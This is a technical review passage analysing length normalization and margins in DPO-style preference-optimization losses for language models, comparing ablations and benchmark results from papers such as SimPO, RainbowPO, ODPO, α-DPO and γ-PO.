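In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) write "DPO" for LN-DPO throughout their experiments. They justify this by citing Ahrabian and colleagues for the claim that LN-DPO is superior, although the best models in that study were practically tied on quality. Wu and Echarghaoui measure how often the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one, which does not measure the length or quality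 of the answers the model writes. As with IPO, readers have to check the implementation to know whether a published "DPO" result comes from a summed or an averaged loss.

### Ablations in newer losses

Three newer papers test normalization inside other preference losses:

- Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, extend SimPO's average log-likelihood to several qualities at once. The loss handles helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following separately, then combines them with weights that change during training. It has no reference model.
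- Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose MMPO, which adds a DPO-style comparison of the two answers to a term that raises their combined likelihood.
- Huang and colleagues propose AttentionPO, which keeps DPO's reference model but gives some tokens more weight than others. They ask the starting model to judge the two answers and weight each token by how much attention the model pays to it when it reaches its verdict.

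The table gives the results for AMoPO and AttentionPO. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent.

| Loss and model | Normalization | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoPO, Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 58.5 | – | 64.4 | 8.63 |
| AMoPO, Qwen2.5 7B | no | 40.5 | – | 62.0 | 8.27 |
| AMoPO, Qwen2.5 14B | yes | 63.9 | – | 73.4 | 9.0 |
| AMoPO, Qwen2.5 14B | no | 50.3 | – | 72.0 | 8.7 |
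| AttentionPO, Llama 3 8B | yes | 55.7 | 62.0 | 44.6 | 6.79 |
| AttentionPO, Llama 3 8B | no | 58.3 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 7.19 |

Scores from the two papers are not comparable because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge with their own prompt, while Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini.

#### AMoPO

Removing normalization from AMoPO lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval's everyday prompts by 18 points at 7B and almost 14 at 14B. On Arena-Hard's technical prompts, the drops were only 2.4 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues do not describe their win rates as length-controlled, so a length adjustment is unlikely to have caused the AlpacaEval drop. At 7B, the version without normalization scored below the model before preference training on AlpacaEval, where that model scored 45.2, but almost 10 points above it on Arena-Hard.

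Liu and colleagues list a β of 0.8 for AMoPO and report no separate value for the version without normalization. A β of 0.8 is very high for summed log-likelihoods. Two whole answers can easily differ by 10 nats, which gives a reward difference of 8. The pair's weight is then below 0.001 if the model ranks the answers correctly and above 0.999 if it ranks them incorrectly. A smaller β might have avoided part of the drop in performance. Like SimPO's own ablation, this one tests a loss with no reference model, so its result does not carry over to DPO.

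Another row in the same ablation is closer to LN-DPO. It adds a reference model to AMoPO and apparently keeps the normalization. This version scored 43.4 percent on AlpacaEval at 7B and 58.5 percent at 14B, about 2 points above plain DPO in each case. On Arena-Hard, it was 3.6 points above DPO at 7B and 1.2 points below it at 14B. AMoPO also changes the prompts and combines three objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. But the results show no sign of a large gain from normalization when a reference model is present.

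#### MMPO

Najafi and Fyshe tested normalization on SmolLM2 360M, a very small model. The normalized version scored higher on average over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 did not improve significantly, with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. One would expect the opposite if normalization mainly suited AlpacaEval. Najafi and Fyshe suggest that normalization helps the model learn more accurate token probabilities, but the normalized loss may also have changed the model less.

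The ablation kept β at 0.05. Unusually, β in MMPO multiplies only the reference model's log-likelihoods, and the loss rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 within each batch, which cancels most of β's effect. The trained model's log-likelihood has no factor in front of it. Dividing it by length shrinks it from perhaps hundreds of nats to a few, which gives the reference model's score much more relative weight. The ablation therefore changes the balance between the two models as well as the treatment of length, and retuning β could not have separated these effects.

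The scale of β also casts doubt on Najafi and Fyshe's finding that DPO beat SimPO in all their experiments. They tried only β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, and their formula for SimPO leaves out the division by length. If their code left it out too, they tested a loss that Meng and colleagues had already found to fail. If the code did divide by length, even their largest β was a quarter of the smallest value in SimPO's original search.

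#### AttentionPO

The ablation by Huang and colleagues is the best controlled of the three for judging LN-DPO, because they kept the reference model and rescaled β. A β of 2.0 at 360 tokens is equivalent to 0.0056 for a summed loss, close to the original 0.005. They tried only that value, but weaker regularization on average is unlikely to explain the result.

Normalization raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points, which is within the benchmark's margin of error. The raw win rate fell by 2.6 points, the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points, and the MT-Bench score by 0.4, back to the level of the model before preference training. One would expect this pattern from tuning to the length-controlled win rate.

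Huang and colleagues suspect a mismatch with the original reinforcement-learning objective. They say the normalized loss maximizes average reward per token, whereas the original objective maximizes an answer's total reward. A simpler possibility is that normalization shortened the answers. Judges would then have rated them lower on the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, and AlpacaEval's regression would have compensated for this. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

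The training data may also have contained little length bias for normalization to correct. In the pairs for this model, the preferred answers averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366. In the original UltraFeedback pairs, preferred answers are 14 percent longer than rejected ones, so normalization has more bias to correct. Huang and colleagues trained another Llama 3 model on those pairs, but ran the normalization ablation only on the data where preferred answers were slightly shorter.

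## RainbowPO's test of the fixed margin

Zhao and colleagues added length normalization and a fixed margin to DPO one at a time, while keeping the reference model. Normalization improved the length-controlled (LC) win rate, but the margin didn't help. Meng and colleagues had found that the margin helped SimPO, and Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by reinterpreting SimPO's margin as a reference policy.

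They sorted more than ten DPO variants by seven components. Three of these are length normalization, the margin and the choice of reference policy. The other four are:

- the link function, which turns the reward difference into a loss (IPO's is a square);
- contextual scaling, which multiplies each pair's reward difference by a factor that depends on how predictable the reference model finds the text;
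- rejection sampling, which filters sampled answers by reward before pairing them;
- a supervised term on the preferred answer.

RainbowPO, the loss they built from the results, combines length normalization, contextual scaling and a new "mixed" reference policy.

### What each component added

The training data follow SimPO's recipe for Llama 3 8B Instruct, using ArmoRM to choose preference pairs from the model's own answers. Zhao and colleagues trained for three epochs and tested on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and Llama 3 70B as a second one. To limit the hyperparameter search, they added components step by step and tuned mainly the settings each one introduced.

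The table gives win rates in percent and average lengths in characters, where reported. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the standard error is about 0.8 points for length-controlled (LC) win rates and 1.5 for raw win rates.

| Loss | GPT-4: LC | GPT-4: raw | Llama: LC | Llama: raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 2,169 |
| DPO + length normalization (LN-DPO) | 44.3 | 42.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 1,942 |
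| DPO + margin | 41.7 | 39.9 | 59.0 | 56.4 | – |
| DPO + mixed reference | 40.2 | 41.3 | 60.7 | 58.0 | – |
| DPO + contextual scaling | 41.1 | 41.4 | 60.1 | 57.9 | – |
| DPO + squared link | 39.5 | 39.1 | 58.1 | 56.3 | – |
| DPO + rejection sampling | 42.9 | 42.5 | 58.9 | 56.0 | – |
| LN-DPO + margin | 42.8 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 59.8 | – |
| LN-DPO + mixed reference | 47.5 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 58.1 | 1,890 |
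| LN-DPO + contextual scaling | 45.9 | 42.4 | 61.9 | 58.2 | – |
| LN-DPO + rejection sampling | 43.2 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 57.0 | – |
| LN-DPO + supervised term | 39.9 | 38.7 | 60.4 | 58.9 | – |

Length normalization shortened answers by 10 percent without changing their raw win rate under the GPT-4 Turbo judge. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error of the difference.

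Other settings changed along with normalization, however. LN-DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while DPO used 3 × 10⁻⁷. If answers average 360 tokens, LN-DPO's β of 10 is also equivalent to a β of about 0.03 in a summed loss, roughly three times DPO's 0.01. Even small changes in training can affect the results. Changing only the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, raised plain DPO's LC win rate by 1.8 points.

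Removing length normalization from the finished RainbowPO had a larger effect. The LC win rate fell from 51.7 to 45.7 percent and the raw rate from 47.9 to 42.4, while answers grew from 1,878 to 2,108 characters. Because the raw rate also fell, the benchmark's length adjustment cannot explain the loss. Zhao and colleagues do not list the settings for this run, so it is unclear how well they retuned β.

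### The margin in DPO

To test the margin, Zhao and colleagues fixed β at its best value for plain DPO and tried γ at 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Performance fell steadily as γ grew. Adding a margin to LN-DPO did not help either.

The sweep is better evidence than the two margin rows in the table. The settings for "DPO + margin" are β = 0.005 and γ = 0.001, and a margin that small changes a pair's weight in the gradient by at most 0.1 percent. That row is therefore mostly a comparison of β = 0.005 with β = 0.01, and its lower raw win rate is almost no evidence about margins. For LN-DPO, the listed γ of 0.05 changes a weight by at most 5 percent. If these were the best settings the search found, they still support the conclusion that a useful margin was hard to find.

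The sweep is also limited because it kept the β that worked best without a margin, and a larger margin might need a different β.

The contrast with SimPO is also less direct than it looks. Zhao and colleagues trained SimPO on the same data and settled on β = 10 and γ = 0.1, a target gap of 0.01 nats per token. Meng and colleagues used a gap of 0.30 for the same starting model and reward model. Zhao and colleagues report no SimPO run without a margin, so their results do not show that the margin helped. The evidence that a margin helps SimPO comes from the SimPO paper's ablation on two Mistral models.

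### The reference model as a margin for each pair

The explanation starts by rearranging DPO's loss. The expression inside its σ is

β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − β[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

The second part depends only on the frozen reference model, so it is a fixed number for each pair. It occupies the same place as γ in the general template. DPO is therefore a loss on the trained model's summed log-likelihoods with a different margin for each pair:

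m(x, y_w, y_l) = β[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the bracket for Llama 3 8B Instruct on SimPO's ArmoRM pairs. Its standard deviation was 46.7 nats, or 0.47 units of reward at β = 0.01, which is about as large as the biggest constant in the sweep. In at least 45.5 percent of pairs, the reference model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, which makes the margin negative.

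A negative margin can make DPO reduce a pair's weight before the model favors the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model's log-likelihood is 40 nats lower for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 10 nats. With β at 0.1, the reward difference is 3 and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.05, although the model still gives the rejected answer a much higher probability. Yang and colleagues treat such pairs as a sign that the reference model is misaligned with human preferences.

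But part of the spread must come from length. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 nats, a preferred answer that is 90 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-likelihood 45 nats lower, regardless of its quality. A single constant cannot offset such differences the way the reference term does, so SimPO can replace that term with a constant only because it also divides each log-likelihood by length.

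### From a constant ratio to SimPO's loss

Zhao and colleagues imagine a "good policy" π_γ that favours the preferred answer by the same normalized amount in every pair:

π_γ(y_w|x)^(1/|y_w|) / π_γ(y_l|x)^(1/|y_l|) = exp(γ).

Taking logarithms, the preferred answer's average log-likelihood under π_γ is always γ nats per token higher. Using π_γ as the reference model in LN-DPO gives

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − βγ ).

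This is SimPO's loss, except that SimPO subtracts γ instead of βγ. To match SimPO exactly, the ratio must be exp(γ/β). The slip does not affect the argument, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the margins. If the code follows the definition of π_γ, the γ of 0.1 in RainbowPO's SimPO run sets a target gap of 0.1 nats per token, instead of the 0.01 it would set in SimPO's loss.

The next step combines this policy with the real reference model:

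π_{α,γ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^α · π_γ(y|x)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Writing ℓ(y) for an answer's average log-likelihood per token, the loss becomes

−log σ( β[ℓ_θ(y_w) − ℓ_θ(y_l)] − αβ[ℓ_ref(y_w) − ℓ_ref(y_l)] − (1−α)γ ).

The loss is LN-DPO when α = 1 and SimPO when α = 0. In between, the margin is a weighted average of the reference model's margin for that pair and a constant. The derivation is not quite exact, because the factor that makes π_{α,γ} sum to one no longer cancels once the two log-probabilities are divided by different lengths. The loss is still usable without this factor.

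The best α was 0.25. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, adding the mixed reference to LN-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.2 points and the raw win rate by 3.5, with slightly shorter answers. The Llama judge's scores barely changed. Adding the mixed reference to plain DPO produced no gain on average, perhaps because an α of 0.25 removes three quarters of the reference term that offsets differences in length.

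The gain over SimPO is less clear. With the same β, γ, learning rate and warm-up, the two losses compare as follows:

| Loss | GPT-4: LC | GPT-4: raw | Llama: LC | Llama: raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (α = 0) | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 1,843 |
| Mixed reference (α = 0.25) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 63.4 | 60.0 | 1,919 |

The difference was sizeable only with the Llama judge. When Zhao and colleagues removed the mixed reference from the finished RainbowPO, the LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge fell by just 1.1 points, while both win rates with the Llama judge rose slightly.

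### Whether the margin is a reference policy

Algebraically, a constant margin and a suitable reference policy are interchangeable in the loss. This equivalence does not explain why the margin helped SimPO but not LN-DPO, because it holds for both. Adding a margin to LN-DPO is the same as using a different reference policy, one that favours each preferred answer by an extra γ/β nats per token.

The policy π_γ also lacks the properties that make DPO's reference model useful. The reference model exists before anyone labels the data, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer, which defines the KL penalty in the original objective. π_γ depends on the labels and is constrained only on the labelled pairs, so many different policies fit its definition. Sometimes no policy fits. For example, if raters prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, a gap of 0.1 nats per token in each of the first two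 pairs forces a gap of 0.2 in the third, which should also be 0.1. RainbowPO's data avoid this problem by using one pair per prompt.

Other papers reach the same loss from a different reference policy, so the loss alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right. *AlphaDPO* (2024) treats SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. After dividing by length, that reference contributes equally to both answers and cancels, so γ remains as a separate constant. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* also assumes a uniform reference and keeps the margin as a home advantage. *DPO Unchained* (2025) fits the margin into a general theory of human choice, as long as γ is not negative.

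The way each loss weights the pairs may explain the contrast more simply. In DPO, a margin of 0.5 raises every pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the optimizer largely cancels this uniform change. SimPO's pairs start with unequal weights. With β = 10 and no margin, a pair that the model ranks correctly by 0.05 nats per token has a weight of 0.38, and one that it ranks incorrectly by the same amount has a weight of 0.62. A margin of 3 raises these weights to 0.92 and 0.97, so the pairs count almost equally. The margin may therefore bring SimPO close to the equal weighting that DPO already has at the start of training. These experiments don't test this explanation directly, and the weights in both losses spread out as training proceeds.

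All of RainbowPO's evidence comes from one 8B model tested on AlpacaEval 2. Zhao and colleagues list tests on other models, Arena-Hard and reasoning tasks as future work.

### ORPO as a length-normalized loss

The same analysis uncovered an earlier use of length normalization. ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne published two months before SimPO, has no reference model and compares the odds of the two answers. It defines p as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so log p is the average log-likelihood. Its preference term is

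−log σ( log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)] ),

and it adds a supervised term on the preferred answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that

log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)] ≥ (log p_w − log p_l)/(1 − p_l).

The right-hand side is SimPO's reward difference with β replaced by 1/(1 − p_l) and no margin. Since −log σ decreases as its argument increases, putting the right-hand side into the loss gives an upper bound on ORPO's preference term. For p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.44 and the right-hand side is 0.41, which give losses of 0.50 and 0.51. The bound is tight when the two probabilities are close.

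Their proof assumes that the preferred answer has the higher average log-likelihood, but the inequality holds without that assumption. Log-odds are a convex function of log p, so the curve never drops below its tangent at p_l, which has slope 1/(1 − p_l).

Although ORPO and SimPO have similar formulas, their results differed widely. After one epoch, ORPO's LC win rate was 22.9 percent, the same as the starting model's, while SimPO's was 48.0 percent. ORPO's supervised term may be partly responsible, since adding one to LN-DPO lowered its score by 4.4 points. ORPO also has no β to tune, and its effective β is only 1.4 when p_l is 0.3, compared with the 10 used for SimPO here.

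### Later tests with the reference model kept

The later tests closest to RainbowPO's add a positive margin to every pair but let its size vary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) includes a baseline called "fixed-margin DPO". Its margin equals the strength that human raters gave each preference, so it is at least 1, twice the largest value in RainbowPO's sweep. On 800 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model scored this baseline higher than plain DPO 54.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 51.4 to 58.2. The figure for a 1B model was 50.6 percent, so large margins do not always harm DPO. At 8B, the baseline's answers were about as long as DPO's.

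Adding length normalization raised the 8B figure to 56.6 percent. Khorasani and colleagues do not report a version with normalization but no margin, so the comparison does not show what the margin adds to LN-DPO.

Yang and colleagues used the same starting model and reward model as RainbowPO. Their loss adds a margin that grows when the reference model assigns a low probability to either answer. Compared with DPO, it raised the LC win rate from 25.1 to 26.6 percent and the raw win rate from 24.6 to 25.2 percent, both within the margin of error. The Arena-Hard score rose from 28.9 to 32.6. The size of the added margin is unclear because the formula divides by the probability of a whole answer. For an answer with a log-likelihood of −300, this division would give a number far too large to train with, so the code presumably computes something else.

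The benefit was much larger with a deliberately poor reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20 percent of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. The LC win rate was 17.2 percent with DPO and 27.6 percent with their loss. The raw win rate was also higher with their loss, at 22.5 percent compared with 16.8, although the answers were 13 percent shorter. An added margin may help DPO mainly when the reference model is poor. RainbowPO's reference was a finished chat model that had written the training answers, which left less for a margin to correct.

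## Margins that differ from pair to pair

A fixed margin sets the same target difference in reward for every pair, whether the preferred answer is far better or only slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from such a margin in DPO. A margin that varies from pair to pair could be more useful because it can reflect how much better the preferred answer is.

Meta's developers varied the margin from pair to pair when they trained the reward model behind Llama 2 in 2023. Their raters marked each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and the loss used a larger margin for stronger preferences.

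### Offsets from quality scores

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought graded margins to DPO. Their method, ODPO, treats the reward of each answer as noisy. Let R_w and R_l be the two rewards plus independent errors from the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, so

P(R_w − R_l > 0) = σ(r_w − r_l) and P(R_w − R_l > Δ) = σ(r_w − r_l − Δ).

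The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The second gives the probability that the preferred answer wins by more than Δ, and maximizing it gives the usual loss with a separate margin Δ for each pair. This justifies a margin more clearly than home advantage does, but it is not a full model of the raters because, as Khorasani and colleagues point out, a label of "much better" does not mean the noisy difference exceeded a particular Δ.

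ODPO sets the offset to

Δ = α · f(s_w − s_l),

where s_w and s_l are quality scores from people or a classifier, and f is an increasing function. In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α to 1 and used the logarithm for f.

The logarithm is negative when the scores differ by less than 1, so ODPO can also reduce a pair's influence. At the start of training, a pair with score gap g has weight σ(log g) = g/(1 + g). This weight is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, 0.50 for a gap of 1 and 0.75 for a gap of 3, compared with DPO's 0.50 for every pair.

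Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on two tasks where a classifier supplied the labels, the offsets and the evaluation scores. They trained models with each loss at many values of β and looked for runs on the Pareto front, where no other run had both a better score and a lower KL divergence from the starting model.

| Task | Model | Training pairs | Share of the Pareto front from ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
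| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 Large | 5,000 / 7,500 / 10,000 | 100% / 66% / 100% |
| Less toxic text | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 8,000 / 9,000 / 10,000 | 100% / 100% / 57% |

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000, DPO came closer.

In the film-review task, much of the effect probably comes from giving near-ties less weight. Scores run from 0 to 2, and two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their starting weight is at most 0.33. The largest offset is only log 2, or 0.69. Using the raw score gap as the offset also beat DPO, but it reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm.

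For the third task, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B to summarize Reddit posts, with offsets based on human ratings from 1 to 7. GPT-4 judged the summaries on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures and preferred ODPO's to DPO's 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of the time. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 percent result is more than two standard errors from an even split.

### A target probability instead of a threshold

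Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the same kind of scores differently. (They abbreviate their method to MMPO, but it is unrelated to the MMPO of Najafi and Fyshe.) They argue that if one answer is only slightly better, raters should prefer it only slightly more than half the time, whereas DPO treats every label as certain. Margin Matching therefore sets a target probability for each pair,

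p = σ(c · (s_w − s_l)),

where c is a scaling factor, and trains the model to match it. With d for the difference in implicit reward, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The loss's gradient pushes the two answers apart with strength p − σ(d), which is zero when d = c · (s_w − s_l). When d is larger than this target, the loss pulls the answers back together, much as IPO does, but with a separate target for each pair.

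The difference from ODPO is clearest when the answers are nearly tied. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes apart two answers scored 8.0 and 7.9 as their reward difference grows, with c and α both set to 1.

| Loss | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap (0.1) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap's logarithm (−2.3) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
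| Margin Matching | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.36 |

When two responses are nearly tied, an offset equal to their score gap gives the pair slightly more influence than it has in DPO. An offset equal to the logarithm of the gap weakens the push to separate the responses but never stops it. Only Margin Matching corrects a model that has become too confident about a near-tie.

Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, on UltraFeedback and on 55,000 examples from SHP, a set of Reddit answers scored by users' votes. These are their MT-Bench scores:

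| Model and data | Before | DPO | Margin Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are small on UltraFeedback and much larger on SHP, where DPO made the 7B model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because SHP's human preferences are noisier. They deliberately sampled pairs with small and large score differences evenly, although earlier work found that training on SHP produces better models when it uses only pairs with large differences. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores, and a developer could instead leave those pairs out.

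The method did worse when Khorasani and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of preference strength. It won 45.8 percent of comparisons with DPO, as scored by a reward model.

### Margins from the model's own likelihoods

Two methods replace SimPO's constant with a margin that needs no quality scores. The first is α-DPO, from *AlphaDPO*. Writing ℓ(y) for an answer's average log-likelihood under the model in training, its loss is

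−log σ( β[ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − γ − α·M* ).

M is the difference in DPO's implicit reward between the two answers, and M* is M after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The margin is therefore larger for pairs that the model has already separated more than average, relative to the reference model. The gradient computation treats M* as a constant. Setting α to zero gives SimPO.

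*AlphaDPO* also states that α = 1 corresponds to DPO, but the formula does not support this. DPO raises a pair's margin when the reference model favours the preferred answer, while α-DPO lowers it.

Whether the reference term raises or lowers the margin may not matter much. In one ablation with Llama 3 8B, where the margin used only the reference model's likelihoods, the length-controlled (LC) win rate was 56.3 percent either way, compared with 55.6 for SimPO and 58.7 for the full α-DPO. The constant γ mattered more for this model. Removing it from α-DPO lowered the LC win rate by 7.5 points and the raw win rate by 6.2. With Mistral 7B, the drops were only 0.4 and 1.3 points.

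Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, propose γ-PO, which recalculates every pair's margin during training from its current reward gap. The margins γ_i in a batch minimize

average of −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ_i) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform),

where p_i is pair i's share of the total margin. The first term moves margin away from pairs with small or negative gaps and towards pairs with large ones. The second keeps the shares nearly equal, more strongly when τ is large. Sun and colleagues apply this to both SimPO and DPO, as γ-SimPO and γ-DPO. They assume that a small gap signals an unreliable label.

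They also prove that changing the margin approximates label smoothing, which treats a share ε of the labels as wrong. But their proof equates the values of the two losses, which makes ε negative for a correctly ranked pair with a reduced margin. Equating the gradients instead gives a positive ε, so the label-smoothing interpretation is better supported than the theorem.

The margins may not vary much in practice. In the version of γ-PO that Khorasani and colleagues implemented, they average a preset γ₀, and the solution satisfies

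γ_i ∝ exp(−(γ₀/τ) · σ(γ_i − (r_w − r_l))).

The largest margin can therefore be at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. With γ₀ = 3 and τ = 20, the τ that worked best for Gemma, the largest margin is at most about 16 percent above the smallest.

The table gives the gains of both methods in percentage points, with SimPO as their starting point. The two papers ran their own baselines.

| Model | LC over SimPO | Raw over SimPO | Arena-Hard over SimPO | LC over DPO | Raw over DPO |
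|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPO, Llama 3 8B | +2.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +6.4 | 0.0 |
| α-DPO, Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | +3.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | +6.8 | +0.3 |
| α-DPO, Mistral 7B | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| α-DPO, Gemma 2 9B | +1.0 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| γ-SimPO, Llama 3 8B | +1.1 | +2.1 | +5.8 | +8.6 | +6.0 |
| γ-SimPO, Mistral 7B | +1.9 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +8.7 | +12.8 |
| γ-SimPO, Gemma 2 9B | +1.1 | +1.4 | +6.7 | +4.2 | +0.1 |
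| γ-SimPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | +5.7 | +6.1 | +5.8 | +6.7 | +2.5 |

Most of the individual gains over SimPO on AlpacaEval are close to the margin of error, but nearly all are in the same direction. For γ-SimPO, the raw win rate rose at least as much as the LC win rate on every model, so the length adjustment cannot explain its gains. α-DPO gained more on the LC win rate in three of four cases, and it only matched DPO's raw win rate in both Llama setups. In one test, α-DPO's LC win rate kept rising with α, while its style-controlled Arena-Hard score rose and then fell. Choosing α by LC win rate would therefore favour a setting that suits AlpacaEval better than Arena-Hard.

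When Sun and colleagues added their margin to DPO, the LC win rate rose by 1.0 to 2.8 points and the raw rate by 0.3 to 2.5.

### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues combine graded margins with an estimate of how reliable the comparisons for a prompt are. Their training data, HelpSteer3, include human ratings of preference strength k from 1 to 3. Their main loss is

−log σ( (r_w − r_l − k) / q(x) ),

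where q(x) is a scale between 0.5 and 2 that depends only on the prompt. A larger q leaves the threshold at k but makes the loss less sensitive to whether the model meets it. Most prompts have only one pair of answers, which is too little to estimate a separate q for each, so a small network predicts it from features of the prompt:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with q = 1, each on four of the groups.
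2. Use each pilot to compute reward differences for the group it did not train on.
3. Fit the network so that q(x) minimizes the loss on these differences, with a small penalty for moving away from q = 1.
4. Freeze the network and train the final model.

The length-normalized version uses LN-DPO's per-token rewards, both in the final loss and when fitting q. Khorasani and colleagues multiplied β by the median answer length of 364.5 tokens, which raised it from 0.05 to 18.2. Their theoretical reason for normalizing the fit is that, in a simplified case, prompts whose answers vary more in length get a larger q even if their preferences are no less certain, and normalization removes this effect.

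The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model compared each model's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts, and GPT-4.1 was the judge for AlpacaEval.

| Loss | Win rate against DPO (%) | AlpacaEval LC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 58.9 | 15.3 |
| ODPO | 52.8 | 17.3 |
| Strength margin | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| Strength margin + normalization | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Strength margin + learned scale | 55.8 | 17.0 |
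| Strength margin + both | 65.3 | 21.6 |

The full method won 65.3 percent of comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 62.0 to 68.6, and its answers were 4 percent shorter than DPO's. The reward model's results were not adjusted for length, so the gain does not depend on adjustment. Khorasani and colleagues report no raw win rates for AlpacaEval.

Normalization and the learned scale each added only 1 or 2 points on their own but more than 10 together. Khorasani and colleagues warn that changing the normalization and refitting the scale at the same time does not isolate either effect, so the apparently strong interaction is uncertain. The scales in the last two rows also came from different pilots, with 1B models for the unnormalized loss and 8B models for the normalized one. In the cleanest comparison, which keeps normalization and the strength margin and changes only the scale, the model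 with a learned scale beat the one with q = 1 in 57.7 percent of cases.

The method also used far more computation than the DPO baseline. The five 8B pilots took 1,133 training steps in total, while the final model and the baseline took 150 each.

### Quality information, noisy labels or tuning

α-DPO and γ-PO cannot owe their gains to new information about quality, because their margins come entirely from likelihoods that the model or its reference already assigns. Sun and colleagues credit γ-PO's gains to its treatment of noisy labels, and they tested this by flipping some of the labels for Mistral 7B at random. The table averages the two AlpacaEval win rates and the Arena-Hard score.

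| Labels flipped | SimPO | γ-SimPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.9 | 29.0 | +2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | +1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | +1.6 |

If γ-PO worked by suppressing wrong labels, its advantage should have grown as more labels were flipped, but it shrank slightly. Random flips also affect pairs with a clear winner, so the test does not rule out a benefit from giving less weight to pairs without one.

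γ-PO moves margin towards pairs with a large lead, but other papers report gains from doing the opposite. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs with a small margin and outperformed its baselines on TL;DR summaries. *AMaPO* (2025) strengthens the signal from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly and suppresses it for pairs already ranked correctly. These results make it doubtful that gains generally depend on favouring confident pairs.

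The scale learned by Khorasani and colleagues may not measure noise either. In an earlier version, they trained the network to predict how much raters disagreed. Its predictions correlated at 0.02 with actual disagreement, but a 1B model trained with this scale won 54.4 percent of comparisons with DPO. The later scale, fitted to the pilots' rewards, gave 55.9 percent.

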